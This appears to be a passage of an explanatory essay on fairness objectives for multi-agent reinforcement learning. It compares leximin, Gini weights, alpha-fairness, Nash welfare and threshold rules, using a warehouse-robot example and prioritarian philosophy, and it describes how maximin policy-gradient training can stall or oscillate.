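The last version depends on the transfer condition, because Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule that satisfies all the other conditions. The rule sets thresholds at equal intervals, say 2, 4, 6 and so on. It first minimizes the number of people below the lowest threshold, then the number below the next, and so on, and it breaks ties by adding up returns with prioritarian weights. This avoids the contradiction, but it treats some transfers to the worst-off as harmful. For example, the rule ranks (0, 2.5) above (1, 1.5), because transferring 1 to the worst-off person pushes a second person below 2.

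### What each rule gives up

Leximin satisfies every condition except aggregation, which its absolute priority for the worst-off rules out.

The utilitarian sum fails non-aggregation. If the worst-off agent gains 2 and each of the best-off loses 1, three losers are enough to make the total fall. A prioritarian sum also fails, although it takes more losers. Suppose it adds the square roots of the agents' returns. Raising one agent from 1 to 3 adds about 0.73 to the sum, and lowering one agent from 100 to 99 subtracts about 0.05, so fifteen such losses outweigh the gain. Smaller losses also outweigh the gain if enough agents bear them.

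Another kind of rule satisfies both aggregation and non-aggregation by giving up replication invariance. A generalized Gini function sorts the returns and adds them up with larger weights on lower ranks. In the geometric version, the best-off agent has a weight of 1, and the weight doubles at each rank down to $2^{n-1}$ for the worst-off of $n$ agents. The other agents' weights add up to $2^{n-1} - 1$, one less than the worst-off agent's weight. So if the worst-off agent gains some amount and stays worst-off, its gain outweighs an equal loss to every other agent, however many there are. Aggregation also holds, because the worst-off agent's weight is finite.

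Fleurbaey and colleagues show what happens to this rule when everyone is duplicated:

| Profile | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 2×5 + 1×5 | 15 |
| (3, 10) | 2×3 + 1×10 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 8×5 + 4×5 + 2×5 + 1×5 | 75 |
| (3, 3, 10, 10) | 8×3 + 4×3 + 2×10 + 1×10 | 66 |

The unequal profile scores one point higher than the alternative when there are two agents, but nine points lower when there are two copies of each. Each agent still faces exactly the same choice as before.

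This is a thought experiment for people, but programs can be copied. In the four-robot warehouse, geometric Gini weights give policy A a score of 86 and policy C only 37.8. Suppose the owner opens more warehouses just like the first, and a designer scores all the robots as one group. If every warehouse follows the same policy, A still ranks above C with six warehouses, but C ranks above A with seven, even though robots in different warehouses never meet. A designer who tested the objective on four robots would therefore get the opposite result on 28.

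Adding one agent can reverse a ranking. If a third agent gets 4 whatever happens, (5, 5) becomes (4, 5, 5), which scores 31, and (3, 10) becomes (3, 4, 10), which scores 30. Asheim and Zuber (2022), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, attribute this to giving up replication invariance. Someone who evaluates a policy has to consider the existence and well-being of people whom it doesn't affect. A designer's choice between two policies can therefore depend on which agents count as members of the group, even when neither policy affects those agents.

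### Counting heads or counting shares

Geometric Gini weights have a further weakness when only the better-off half of a group gains, because those agents may need enormous gains to outweigh a loss to the worst-off. Minimal aggregation doesn't cover this case. It applies only when everyone else gains, including the second worst-off agent, who alone has half the weight of the worst-off. In a group of ten, the five best-off agents have a combined weight of 31, against 512 for the worst-off, so each of them must gain more than 16 times what the worst-off agent loses to outweigh the loss. In a group of a hundred, each of the fifty best-off must gain about 560 trillion times as much.

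When weights fall more slowly, the problem arises only in larger populations. In Asheim and Zuber (2014), *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, a discount factor sets how quickly weights fall from one rank to the next. At one extreme it gives a prioritarian or utilitarian sum, and at the other a version of leximin. Sakamoto tries a factor of 1.01, so that each agent has about one percent less weight than the next agent down, and counts returns by their square roots. A million people at 100 then rank above a population with one person at 90, 999 at 100 and 999,000 at 300, so avoiding a ten-point loss for one person outweighs a 200-point gain for each of 999,000 others.

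Sakamoto compares this problem to the leveling-down objection, but the comparison is loose because somebody gains. This problem is that of the costly agent, which returns when the group is large enough.

He therefore asks for more than minimal aggregation and considers two versions. In the first, a small loss to one agent is outweighed if at least a fixed *number* of others gain enough. In the second, at least a fixed *proportion* of the group must gain enough.

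Counting by number contradicts non-aggregation even without replication invariance or the transfer condition. Take a group with 6 agents at 2 and 180 at 100. Suppose a gain of 2 for a worst-off agent outweighs a loss of 1 for each of the best-off, and gains of 5 for any ten agents outweigh a loss of 1 for any other agent.

1. Each of the six poor agents gains 2 in turn, and each time all 180 rich agents lose 1. The poor are now at 4 and the rich at 94.
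2. Each poor agent then loses 1 three times. Each time, a different set of ten rich agents gains 5. The 18 losses use up all 180 rich agents, so the poor are now at 1 and the rich at 99.

Under these conditions, no step makes things worse, yet everyone ends up one point lower than at the start. The argument doesn't involve copying the group, but the group must be large enough. So someone who wants non-aggregation can't say that a thousand large gains always outweigh one small loss, whatever the size of the group.

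Counting by proportion is compatible with non-aggregation if replication invariance goes. The example above doesn't work with proportions, because a separate half of the group can't gain for each of 18 losses. Sakamoto's rule adds a penalty for returns below a line $q$ to the ordinary average:

$$V_n(u) = \lambda_n \sum_{i:\,u_i < q} (u_i - q) \;+\; (1 - \lambda_n)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i .$$

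The penalty is a total, while the second part is an average, so a point below the line counts for more relative to a point above it as the group grows. With $\lambda_n = 0.4$, a point below the line counts $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}n$ times as much as one above it, which is about 4 times in a group of four and 68 times in a group of a hundred. With this value, a gain of 2 for an agent who stays below the line outweighs a loss of 1 for each agent who stays above it, whatever the group's size. In any group of three or more, gains of 2 each for at least half of the group outweigh a loss of 1 for one agent.

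With the line at 5 deliveries, this rule ranks policy A well above policy C. It still reverses some rankings when the group is copied. For four robots, it scores (1, 12, 12, 12) at 3.95 and (2, 10, 10, 10) at 3.6. With two copies of each robot, the scores are 2.35 and 2.4, so the second distribution ranks higher.

The rule can also require one agent to lose a great deal. Sakamoto imagines a huge society in which one person falls from 0 to −100 so that everyone else can rise from 100 to 200. With $\lambda_n = 0.2$ and the line at 0, the change counts as an improvement under his rule. He calls this judgment morbid and suggests capping the value of gains to the well-off, so that large gains above a certain level would be almost worthless.

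### Which condition is easiest to give up?

A designer should give up weak Pareto last, because without it the objective could rank one outcome above another that is better for everyone. Transitivity isn't really optional either, because any objective that ranks profiles by a single score is automatically transitive.

Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon suggested comparing two outcomes by the strongest complaint that any individual has against each. Fleurbaey and colleagues measure the complaint of someone who gets less in one outcome than in the other by the difference between the square roots of the two amounts. The better outcome is the one whose strongest complaint is smaller. This ranking is not transitive, because (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15). A training algorithm that always moved to the better of two policies could cycle through these three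 outcomes forever.

Measuring complaints against the best each agent could get under any available policy removes the cycle, and (1, 0, 17) wins among the three profiles. But if (0, 0, 25) is no longer available, (1, 1, 15) wins instead, so removing an option the group wouldn't have chosen changes its choice. Two of the three authors consider this unacceptable, but the third doesn't. It would at least be awkward in training, where an algorithm keeps finding new policies.

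A more practical option is to restrict aggregation to agents below some line. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe rules that first minimize the total shortfall from a poverty line, giving more weight to deeper poverty, and then break ties with a prioritarian sum. These rules satisfy replication invariance and strong Pareto. They are similar to summing returns only up to a cutoff, and they have the same drawback. With a cutoff of 5, (4.91, 5, 5, 5) ranks above (4.9, 100, 100, 100). This may be acceptable if a contract requires 5 deliveries and any more are a bonus, but it is hard to defend if the cutoff is arbitrary.

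Replication invariance looks like the obvious condition to drop if the group will never change. Fleurbaey and colleagues find it compelling, but they mention one reason to doubt it: a given degree of inequality may be more alarming in a large population because more people suffer from it. That may explain why priority should grow with the number of badly off agents, but it doesn't explain why seven separate warehouses should follow a different policy from one.

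A designer may not have to reject the condition. In *Whither Social Choice?*, Fleurbaey lists a second way out, which is to consider only populations up to a certain size and adopt a strong aversion to inequality. Take the amounts from the forty-robot proof, and suppose that each of a robot's first 5 deliveries counts for 6 points and each later one for 1. In groups of up to 13 robots, a gain of 2 for the worst-off robot is worth 12 points, and a loss of 1 by each of the others costs at most 12. In groups of four or more, a slow robot's loss of 1 costs 6 points, and gains of 2 for all the others are worth at least 6. One fixed weight therefore satisfies both demands for every group of 4 to 13 robots, a limited range but one that would include many real groups.

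The remaining option is to give up non-aggregation. This seems wrong for Jones, because no viewer loses anything comparable to what he suffers. The case for non-aggregation is weaker if all the robots work for one owner who cares about deliveries. That owner has no reason to mind whether one robot loses seven deliveries or seventy robots each lose a tenth of one. If each robot serves a different person, the small losses fall on separate people and Scanlon's argument applies again, provided the worst-off person has something serious to lose.

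## Does prioritarian weighting avoid both problems?

Prioritarian weighting never favors leveling down if all returns are positive and the designer applies it to expected returns over the whole episode. It also lets the group refuse to help an agent when helping would reduce the other agents' returns too much. But the designer has to decide how large a reduction is too much, and there is no neutral way to do so.

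### From the Priority View to a formula

Parfit's Priority View doesn't specify how much more a benefit matters when its recipient is worse off. According to Weber, the usual reading is that each extra unit of well-being has less moral importance than the one before it. For a group of agents, this means maximizing

$$W(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(u_i),$$

where $\varphi$ is a strictly concave, increasing function, so its value rises with the return, but less and less steeply. If one agent gains and nobody loses, at least one term rises and none falls, so the sum satisfies strong Pareto. A stuck agent adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it has no effect on the ranking.

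Weber shows that a looser reading can lead to leveling down. Suppose we multiply each agent's entire gain or loss by a weight that depends only on where the agent started, such as 1 divided by its starting return. Three robots then make two moves:

1. From (10, 2, 2) to (2, 1, 12). The weighted losses are 8/10 and 1/2, and the weighted gain is 10/2, so this counts as an improvement.
2. From (2, 1, 12) to (2, 2, 2). The weighted gain is 1/1 and the weighted loss is 10/12, so this counts as an improvement too.

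Together, the two moves take eight deliveries from the first robot and help nobody. The sum of logarithms gives the same weights at the starting point but adjusts them as returns change. It ranks profiles by the product of their returns, which falls from 40 to 24 after the first move and to 8 after the second, so both moves lower the sum.

Learning algorithms have to deal with this difference. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *$\alpha$-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, weight each agent's estimated gain from a policy change according to its return under the current policy. They prove that the weighted total can overstate the true improvement but never understates it. They subtract a penalty for moving far from the current policy because the weights are accurate only for small changes.

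### Alpha-fairness

The best-known family of such sums is alpha-fairness, which comes from research on sharing network capacity. For positive returns, it is

$$W_\alpha(u) = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1, \\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_i \ln u_i & \text{if } \alpha = 1. \end{cases}$$

Alpha-fairness is the utilitarian sum at $\alpha = 0$, ranks profiles by the product of their returns (Nash welfare) at $\alpha = 1$, and approaches maximin as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. For every finite $\alpha$, the slope of each term, $u_i^{-\alpha}$, is positive, so alpha-fairness satisfies strong Pareto and never levels down.

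The slopes also determine how much one agent may lose for another's benefit. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, give the exchange rate: a small gain for agent $i$ exactly offsets a loss for agent $j$ that is

$$\left(\frac{u_j}{u_i}\right)^{\alpha}$$

times as large. For robots at 2 and 10 deliveries, the ratio of returns is 5, which gives the rates below. The last two columns show the scores of policy A, (2, 10, 10, 10), and policy C, (2.1, 3, 3, 3).

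| Alpha | Loss at 10 that offsets a gain of 1 at 2 | Score of A | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.60 | 4.04 |
| 2 | 25 | −0.80 | −1.48 |
| 5 | 3,125 | −0.016 | −0.022 |

Policy A wins in every row, even at $\alpha = 5$, where the fast robots lose only 210 deliveries under C for each one that robot 1 gains. Although 210 is far below the rate of 3,125, that rate applies only while the fast robots are at 10, and it is below 8 by the time they have fallen to 3. If the group must choose one policy or the other, C overtakes A only at an $\alpha$ of about 7.1.

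If the group can choose between A and C at random before each episode, it starts to use C at a lower alpha. Shifting slightly from A to C loses the fast robots a combined 210 deliveries for each one robot 1 gains, and this improves the objective once $5^\alpha$ is greater than 210, or at an alpha of about 3.3. At $\alpha = 5$, the best mixture uses C in 57 percent of episodes, so the fast robots drop to about 6 deliveries each while robot 1 gains less than 0.06. Above an alpha of about 15, the group always uses C. A designer who picks an alpha of 5 because it still ranks A above C could get a policy much closer to maximin than expected.

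### No value of alpha is neutral

Setting alpha to 0 is itself a position on fairness, because it counts a delivery equally whichever robot makes it. Setting alpha to 1 counts equal percentage changes equally. Raising robot 1 from 2 to 2.1 is a gain of 5 percent, so it can justify cutting one other robot's return by up to 4.8 percent, whether that robot makes ten deliveries or a million.

With alpha above 1, a small gain can outweigh an arbitrarily large loss. At $\alpha = 2$, raising robot 1 from 2 deliveries to 2.1 adds $1/2 - 1/2.1$, which is exactly $1/42$, to the score. Cutting another robot from a million deliveries to 42 subtracts slightly less than $1/42$. The exchange therefore raises the score, however many deliveries the other robot started with. The problem of the costly agent returns, but only when the other agent is far enough ahead.

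With $\alpha$ below 1, one agent can lose everything for a limited gain to another. At $\alpha = 0.5$, (10, 10) ties with (0, 40). At $\alpha = 1$, (10, 10) ties with (1, 100) and (0.1, 1,000), and at $\alpha = 2$ with about (5.03, 1,000). Chen and Hooker consider it an anomaly that, for $\alpha$ of 1 or more, equality can be no better than arbitrarily extreme inequality. But at $\alpha = 2$ the poorer agent always keeps more than 5 in such a tie, so it is better protected than at $\alpha = 0.5$. The inequality is extreme because the rule gives so little weight to the other agent's enormous gains.

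Chen and Hooker also say that alpha has no apparent meaning apart from its role in the formula, so it is hard to know what value suits an application. A designer could instead derive alpha from an exchange rate. For example, accepting a loss of up to 8 deliveries at 10 for one more delivery at 2 implies an alpha of about 1.29. But the same alpha also permits a loss of about 157 deliveries at 100 for one more at 2, which the designer may not want. Under alpha-fairness, every exchange rate depends on the ratio of returns. A different concave function could match the designer's initial exchange rate but give different rates at other levels.

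When the agents are people, measuring how well off they are is a further problem. Parfit (1997) warned in *Equality and Priority* that the figures in his examples "misleadingly suggest precision" and doubted that precise differences exist even in principle. It may be hard to measure how much each of a robot's deliveries matters to someone, even though the deliveries are easy to count.

In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) use averages that rank profiles in the same way as alpha-fairness. They warn that small changes in the parameter can lead to very different policies. Their algorithm therefore produces a small set of policies, at least one of which scores close to the best possible for any value of the parameter. In a healthcare example where "close" meant at least 60 percent of the best possible score, the algorithm found three policies, and the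 researchers compared how these affected people of different ages and levels of education.

In the warehouse, no policy gives any robot more than 5 percent above what it gets under A. Policy A therefore reaches at least 95 percent of the highest possible average for every value of alpha, including the one that gives maximin. A designer who can't decide on an alpha but would accept a 5 percent shortfall can choose A.

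### Zero and negative returns

Alpha-fairness needs positive returns. If robot 1's motor fails and it makes no deliveries, every policy has a Nash welfare of 0, so the rule cannot rank the policies, and maximin has the same problem. With alpha above 1, every policy scores minus infinity.

Negative returns are worse, because the product of two losses is positive. The product of (3, 3) is 9, while the product of (−4, −4) is 16, so a program that maximized the raw product would choose the outcome that is worse for both agents. Negative returns do occur, as *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) includes a game in which one configuration leaves the poorest agent at a loss.

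A common solution is to add a constant to every return first. Xu and colleagues do this in their objective, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* adds 5 when it calculates Nash welfare. The constant also weakens priority. With 5 added to every return, the exchange rate between robots at 2 and 10 is $(15/7)^\alpha$, which at $\alpha = 2$ is about 4.6 instead of 25. In a straight choice between A and C, the alpha at which the choice switches to C rises from about 7.1 to about 20. Designers should therefore choose the constant as carefully as alpha.

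Returns slightly above zero can still make learning difficult. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) uses the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product, and notes that it isn't Lipschitz when returns are small, so the score can change arbitrarily fast relative to the returns. The geometric mean of (0, 10, 10, 10) is 0, but that of (0.0001, 10, 10, 10) is 0.56. A tiny error in estimating the worst-off agent's return can therefore cause a large error in the score.

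### The case for Nash welfare

Mathematical arguments for Nash welfare try to justify an alpha of 1 in particular. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, propose four axioms for scoring a policy by the agents' expected returns:

- **Pareto optimality:** this is the same condition as strong Pareto.
- **Anonymity:** the score doesn't depend on which agent has which label.
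- **Continuity:** if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality:** the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each agent's returns under them.

They prove that Nash welfare is the only measure that satisfies all four conditions, apart from measures that always give the same ranking as it does. Maximin fails Pareto optimality and the condition on ratios, while generalized Gini functions fail only the condition on ratios. Nash welfare satisfies Pareto optimality only if returns are positive, because when one agent's return is 0, the product of returns stays 0 however much the others gain.

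A case with two agents shows why the condition on ratios leads to the product. Suppose that doubling the first agent's return and halving the second's were an improvement. It would then be an improvement from any starting point, by the condition on ratios. Doubling the second agent's return and halving the first's would also be an improvement, by anonymity. But making both changes returns the agents to where they started, and an outcome can't be better than itself. So the original change must be neutral, as it is under the product.

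Much therefore depends on whether only ratios should matter. If robot 1 earned 10 points per delivery instead of 1, policy A would give (20, 10, 10, 10) and policy C would give (21, 3, 3, 3). Maximin would switch from preferring C to preferring A, while Nash welfare would rank the policies as before. Fan and colleagues see this invariance as a practical advantage because the designer doesn't have to tune the relative scales of different agents' rewards.

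However, the condition prevents us from using the fact that 2 deliveries is fewer than 10, which is relevant if returns are comparable, as we have assumed. Chen and Hooker make a similar criticism of an axiom behind Nash's original bargaining solution, which they say arguably excludes the comparisons we need to judge fairness. The condition is more attractive if each agent's reward has its own arbitrary scale, but even then the designer has to decide what counts as zero.

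Nash welfare also comes with a useful guarantee. Mandal and Gan prove that each of $n$ agents gets at least $1/n$ of what it would get under a maximin policy. Let $u^*$ be the best profile under Nash welfare and $v$ any other achievable profile. If the group can mix policies, a small move from $u^*$ toward $v$ can't raise the sum of logarithms, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v_i}{u_i^*} \le n .$$

No term in this sum is negative, so none can exceed $n$. Because $v$ can be any achievable profile, each agent gets at least $1/n$ of its own maximum. In the warehouse, this guarantees robot 1 about half a delivery and each fast robot 2.5. The guarantee protects both the agent that is hard to help and the agents that might lose out by helping it, but it is weak in large groups.

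Nash welfare, the product of the agents' scores, can still favor an outcome with a much lower total. When *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* used it to select settings in a harvesting game, some of the agents became equal by producing less, which the paper calls the metric's failure mode. By the same scores, this can't have been leveling down, because the product can be higher only if the score at some rank, from lowest to highest, is higher.

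### Weights that depend on rank

The weights of a generalized Gini function depend on rank instead of level. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$G(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1 .$$

Positive weights ensure that the weighted objective satisfies strong Pareto, and decreasing weights make it favor transfers from better-off agents to worse-off ones. Unlike alpha-fairness, it needs no adjustment when returns are zero or negative.

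Suppose each rank has twice the weight of the rank above it. In (2, 10, 10, 10), a small gain for the worst-off robot counts eight times as much as the same gain for the best-off. In (9.9, 10, 10, 10) it still counts eight times as much, although the worst-off robot is barely behind. Alpha-fairness with $\alpha = 2$ gives ratios of 25 and 1.02, which better reflect how far behind the worst-off robot is.

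A Gini function is therefore not prioritarian in Parfit's sense, since an agent's weight depends on how many others are below it. It is closer to moderate egalitarianism. Chen and Hooker describe a function by Eisenhandler and Tzur that equals the total minus the sum of all pairwise gaps divided by the number of agents. For four agents, this weights the returns, sorted from lowest to highest, by 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. When the robots go from (2, 10, 10, 10) to (2, 2, 2, 2), the penalty for inequality falls by 6 and the total falls by 24. Leveling down thus counts as a small benefit in this function, unlike in a prioritarian sum, even though it always lowers the function's overall value.

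### Thresholds

Another approach is to follow maximin until it becomes too expensive. Williams and Cookson proposed such a rule for two people, and Hooker and Williams extended it to any number. Chen and Hooker give the extended version as

$$W(u) = (n-1)\Delta + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{u_i - \Delta,\; u_{\min}\} .$$

An agent within $\Delta$ of the lowest return counts as disadvantaged, and the rule treats it as if it had the lowest return. Every other agent counts at its actual return. Setting $\Delta$ to 0 gives the utilitarian sum, and a large enough $\Delta$ gives maximin.

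Chen and Hooker prefer $\Delta$ to alpha because $\Delta$ has a practical meaning. A designer can ask whether a robot that is three deliveries ahead of the slowest should still count as disadvantaged. With $\Delta = 3$, policy A scores 32 and policy C scores 17.4. C scores higher than A only when $\Delta$ is above about 7.87, which is just below the value at which the rule would count robots with 10 deliveries as disadvantaged alongside robot 1.

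But both of maximin's problems remain among the agents within $\Delta$ of the lowest. With $\Delta = 3$, (2, 4, 4, 4) ties with (2, 2, 2, 2), because the rule doesn't count how far the other three are above the minimum. It also ranks (2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1) above (2, 5, 5, 5), so three robots lose 2.9 deliveries each while the fourth gains 0.1. Chen and Hooker point out that the rule doesn't account for disadvantaged parties other than the very worst-off, and describe a version that does, using leximin instead of maximin.

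Williams and Cookson also suggested the opposite order, which starts by maximizing the sum and switches to maximin when inequality becomes too great. In Chen and Hooker's extension to larger groups, giving more to an agent who is already more than $\Delta$ above the lowest doesn't raise the score if other agents' returns stay the same. This allows leveling down at the top, because such agents could lose everything above that threshold without lowering the score.

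### Many small gains

A prioritarian sum aggregates gains and losses across agents, so enough trivial gains to well-off agents can outweigh one large loss to a badly off agent. The number of gains needed depends on $\alpha$. Suppose robot 1 falls from 2 deliveries to 1, and each of many robots at 10 gains a tenth of a delivery. At $\alpha = 1$, it takes 70 such gains to outweigh the loss. At $\alpha = 2$ it takes 506, and at $\alpha = 5$ about 240,000.

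Parfit compares two hells. In Hell One, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In Hell Two, a billion people each suffer one minute of agony, for a slightly larger total. Parfit thinks Hell One is clearly worse, and prioritarians can explain this because each of the fifteen is so much worse off than anyone in Hell Two. Telic egalitarians can't explain it by inequality, since everyone within each hell is equally badly off.

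However, this explanation depends on how many people are in Hell Two. If priority makes each minute of agony for the fifteen people in Hell One count a thousand times as much on average, Hell Two is again worse at about 789 billion people. Someone who thinks that no number of single minutes could be worse than Hell One can't support that view with a larger weight alone. This may not matter much for a group of four robots, because only three other robots have gains that could add up.

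### One person's choice under risk

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) object that prioritarians treat a choice between two possible futures of one person like a choice between two people. In their example, a healthy young adult will soon become either bedridden or slightly impaired, with equal probability. One treatment would reduce the severe impairment, and another would cure the slight one. She can take only one, must take it before she knows which condition she will have, and is indifferent between the two treatments.

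Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a stranger choosing for her should be indifferent too. But they think the stranger should treat the severe condition if half of a group will become bedridden and the other half slightly impaired. Prioritarians favor treating the severe condition in both cases, because the benefit goes to someone who would otherwise be worse off. According to Otsuka and Voorhoeve, prioritarians ignore the fact that one person's possible loss can be compensated by her own possible gain, but not by someone else's.

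Parfit discusses similar cases involving two strangers, Tom and Ted. Someone very badly off is at level 10, and treatment X would raise them to 20. Someone very well off is at 80, and treatment Y would raise them to 91. The table shows which treatment each rule favors, using the sum of logarithms for both versions of the prioritarian rule.

| Case | Utilitarian sum | Welfare of expected levels | Expected welfare | Otsuka and Voorhoeve |
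|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom is badly off, Ted is well off | Y | X | X | X |
| One is badly off, but we don't know which | Y | Y | X | X |
| Tom alone is equally likely to be either | Y | Y | X | Y |

So the objection applies to expected welfare, which takes the logarithm of each possible outcome before averaging. A designer who averages first avoids the objection when there is one person, but disagrees with Otsuka and Voorhoeve when there are two and nobody knows which one is badly off. Neither version matches all three of their judgments. Their judgment about Tom alone also sets aside any inequality between him and people outside the example.

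Parfit defends choosing X in all three cases. He argues that the last two are the same from Tom's point of view, because in both Tom may be badly off or well off, and the treatments would affect him in the same way. If Tom could complain about Y in one case, he could make the same complaint in the other. Parfit also thinks we should be more cautious when choosing for someone else than that person would have to be. If the person is conscious and prefers Y, prioritarians can respect that choice because they can also value autonomy.

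This seems a good answer to the claim that choosing X for Tom would be unreasonable. A stranger doesn't have to gamble on Tom's behalf just because the gamble might bring him a larger benefit. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) also rejects the objection. According to Weber, Porter argues that the separateness of persons can't rule out every trade-off between people, so critics have to show why the trade-offs that prioritarians accept are impermissible.

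Otsuka and Voorhoeve have another pair of cases that doesn't assume we should maximize one person's expected benefit. In Parfit's version, Jack can either live to 70 for certain or have an equal chance of living to 60 or 90. Suppose the prioritarian weights slightly favor the gamble. Now suppose the potential loss falls on Jack and the potential gain goes to Jill. Without the gamble, both live to 70. With it, either Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90. The weighted gains and losses are the same as before, so a prioritarian who looks only at outcomes must favor this gamble too. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think taking it may be wrong, because Jack bears all the risk and has no chance of benefiting.

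Parfit replies that prioritarians can also give priority to people whose prospects are worse. Jack's life expectancy is 75 if he alone takes the gamble, but 65 if he bears the risk for Jill, whose life expectancy rises to 80. The reason to gamble is therefore weaker when both are involved, perhaps weak enough to make the gamble wrong. This explains the difference between the cases, but a matching objective for agents would need more than one concave sum over outcomes. It would have to score expected returns as well as the returns in each outcome, and weight one against the other.

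Weber discusses another solution, by the philosopher Andrew Williams, who treats priority as a view about people's claims on one another. On this view, people have a claim to the best expected result when only their own interests are at stake, but when interests conflict, the worse off have stronger claims. Weber thinks this could work, but it weakens one of the original reasons for preferring priority to equality, since on Parfit's account deontic egalitarians also avoid the leveling-down objection.

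## How are agents trained to raise the lowest return, and where does it fail?

A welfare function only ranks joint policies, so a designer needs a learning algorithm to find a highly ranked one. For maximin, the simplest algorithm estimates every agent's return, picks the agent with the lowest estimate and adjusts the joint policy to raise that agent's return. This can fail when the lowest agent's return won't rise, when two agents have nearly equal returns or when the estimates are noisy.

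### One round of training

*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* describes this algorithm for a central controller that chooses all the agents' actions. The controller's policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. Each round of training has six steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes $\mathcal D$, recording the states, actions and rewards.
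2. Add up each agent's rewards in each episode.
3. Average these totals over the batch to estimate each agent's expected return.
4. Find the agent $k$ with the lowest estimate.
5. Compute an update from that agent's returns alone:

$$g = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal D} R_k(\tau)\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h).$$

6. Add a small multiple of $g$ to $\theta$.

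Here $R_k(\tau)$ is agent $k$'s return in episode $\tau$, and the gradient after it is the direction to change $\theta$ to make action $a_h$ more likely in state $s_h$. The update reinforces each episode's actions in proportion to agent $k$'s return. Apart from step 4, this is the standard policy-gradient method for a single agent.

Ju and colleagues tested the method on random problems with two agents, two states, two actions and three steps per episode. With 20 episodes per round, it came close to the optimum within 1,000 rounds. But they drew every reward at random between 0.15 and 0.95, so neither agent was likely to be stuck. The three failures below are deductions from the formula, except where an experiment is mentioned.

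### When the lowest agent is stuck

Suppose agent $k$ gets the same return $c$ in every episode. Then

$$\mathbb E[g] = c\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{h}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\Bigr] = 0,$$

because the probabilities of the possible actions always add up to 1, so the changes that would make each action more likely cancel out on average. The result is the same if the agent's return varies by chance but its distribution doesn't depend on the policy.

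Suppose robot 1 always makes two deliveries, whatever the group does. While one of the fast robots makes fewer than two, that robot has the lowest return and the group keeps learning. Once all three fast robots make more than two, robot 1 has the lowest return and the expected update is zero. Training therefore tends to stall near policy B, (2, 2, 2, 2), even if policy A is possible. If robot 1's motor is dead, its return is 0 in every episode, so $g$ is exactly zero from the start and the others never learn.

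With a constant return of 2, the updates average to zero, but each one still moves the parameters at random. Subtracting robot 1's average return from $R_k$, a common way to reduce noise, would stop this drift, but the other robots still wouldn't learn anything.

An agent that could improve can also look stuck. Early in training, a robot may make no deliveries in a batch of 20 episodes. Its estimated return is then the lowest, and its update is exactly zero, even if it could learn to make many deliveries.

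Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) observed a similar failure in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner moves through a maze with one item of type 1 near one exit and three items of type 2 near another. It gets a separate return for each type, and these play the role of two agents' returns. A conventional algorithm, included for comparison, was trained to maximize the expected minimum of the two returns. It collected 0.64 items of type 1 and 0.60 of type 2 on average, while an algorithm trained on the average of the two returns collected 0.76 and 2.56. Training on the minimum therefore produced a lower minimum. Park and colleagues explain that the estimated minimum started at zero and stayed there until the learner collected both types, which rarely happened early on. The algorithm trained on the minimum didn't use policy gradients, but it too lacked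 a signal from the lowest return.

Regret, the usual theoretical measure of success, can't reveal this problem. It is how far the algorithm's minimum falls short of the best possible minimum. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025) uses it to study how to divide items among agents whose valuations the algorithm has to learn. If the best possible minimum is zero, regret is zero whatever the algorithm does, and the paper excludes this case.

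### When two agents are nearly equal

Let $p$ be the probability that X and Y both see the movie rather than the ballet. X's expected return is $1+p$ and Y's is $2-p$, so the highest possible minimum is 1.5, at $p=0.5$. Suppose each update changes $p$ by 0.1, and training has reached $p=0.45$. X's expected return is lower, at 1.45, so the update raises $p$ to 0.55. Now Y's is lower, at 1.45, so the next update returns $p$ to 0.45. Training keeps alternating between these two values of $p$, and the minimum stays at 1.45.

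This failure is usually milder than the previous one. Smaller steps reduce the loss, and steps that shrink at a suitable rate eliminate it in this example. However, Ju and colleagues use a fixed step size, and a single update to a neural network can change behavior by much more than the designer intended.

### Why the estimated minimum is too low

Suppose two agents each have an expected return of 5, but in any episode each independently gets 4 or 6 with equal probability. If we estimate each agent's expected return from one episode, the lower estimate is 6 only if both agents got 6, which has a probability of one quarter. Otherwise it is 4. The estimated minimum is therefore 4.5 on average, although the true minimum is 5. If we average each agent's returns over two episodes, the estimated minimum is 4.625 on average, and with 20 episodes it is about 4.87. The error grows with the number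 of agents, so with ten such agents and one episode, the estimated minimum is about 4.002 on average.

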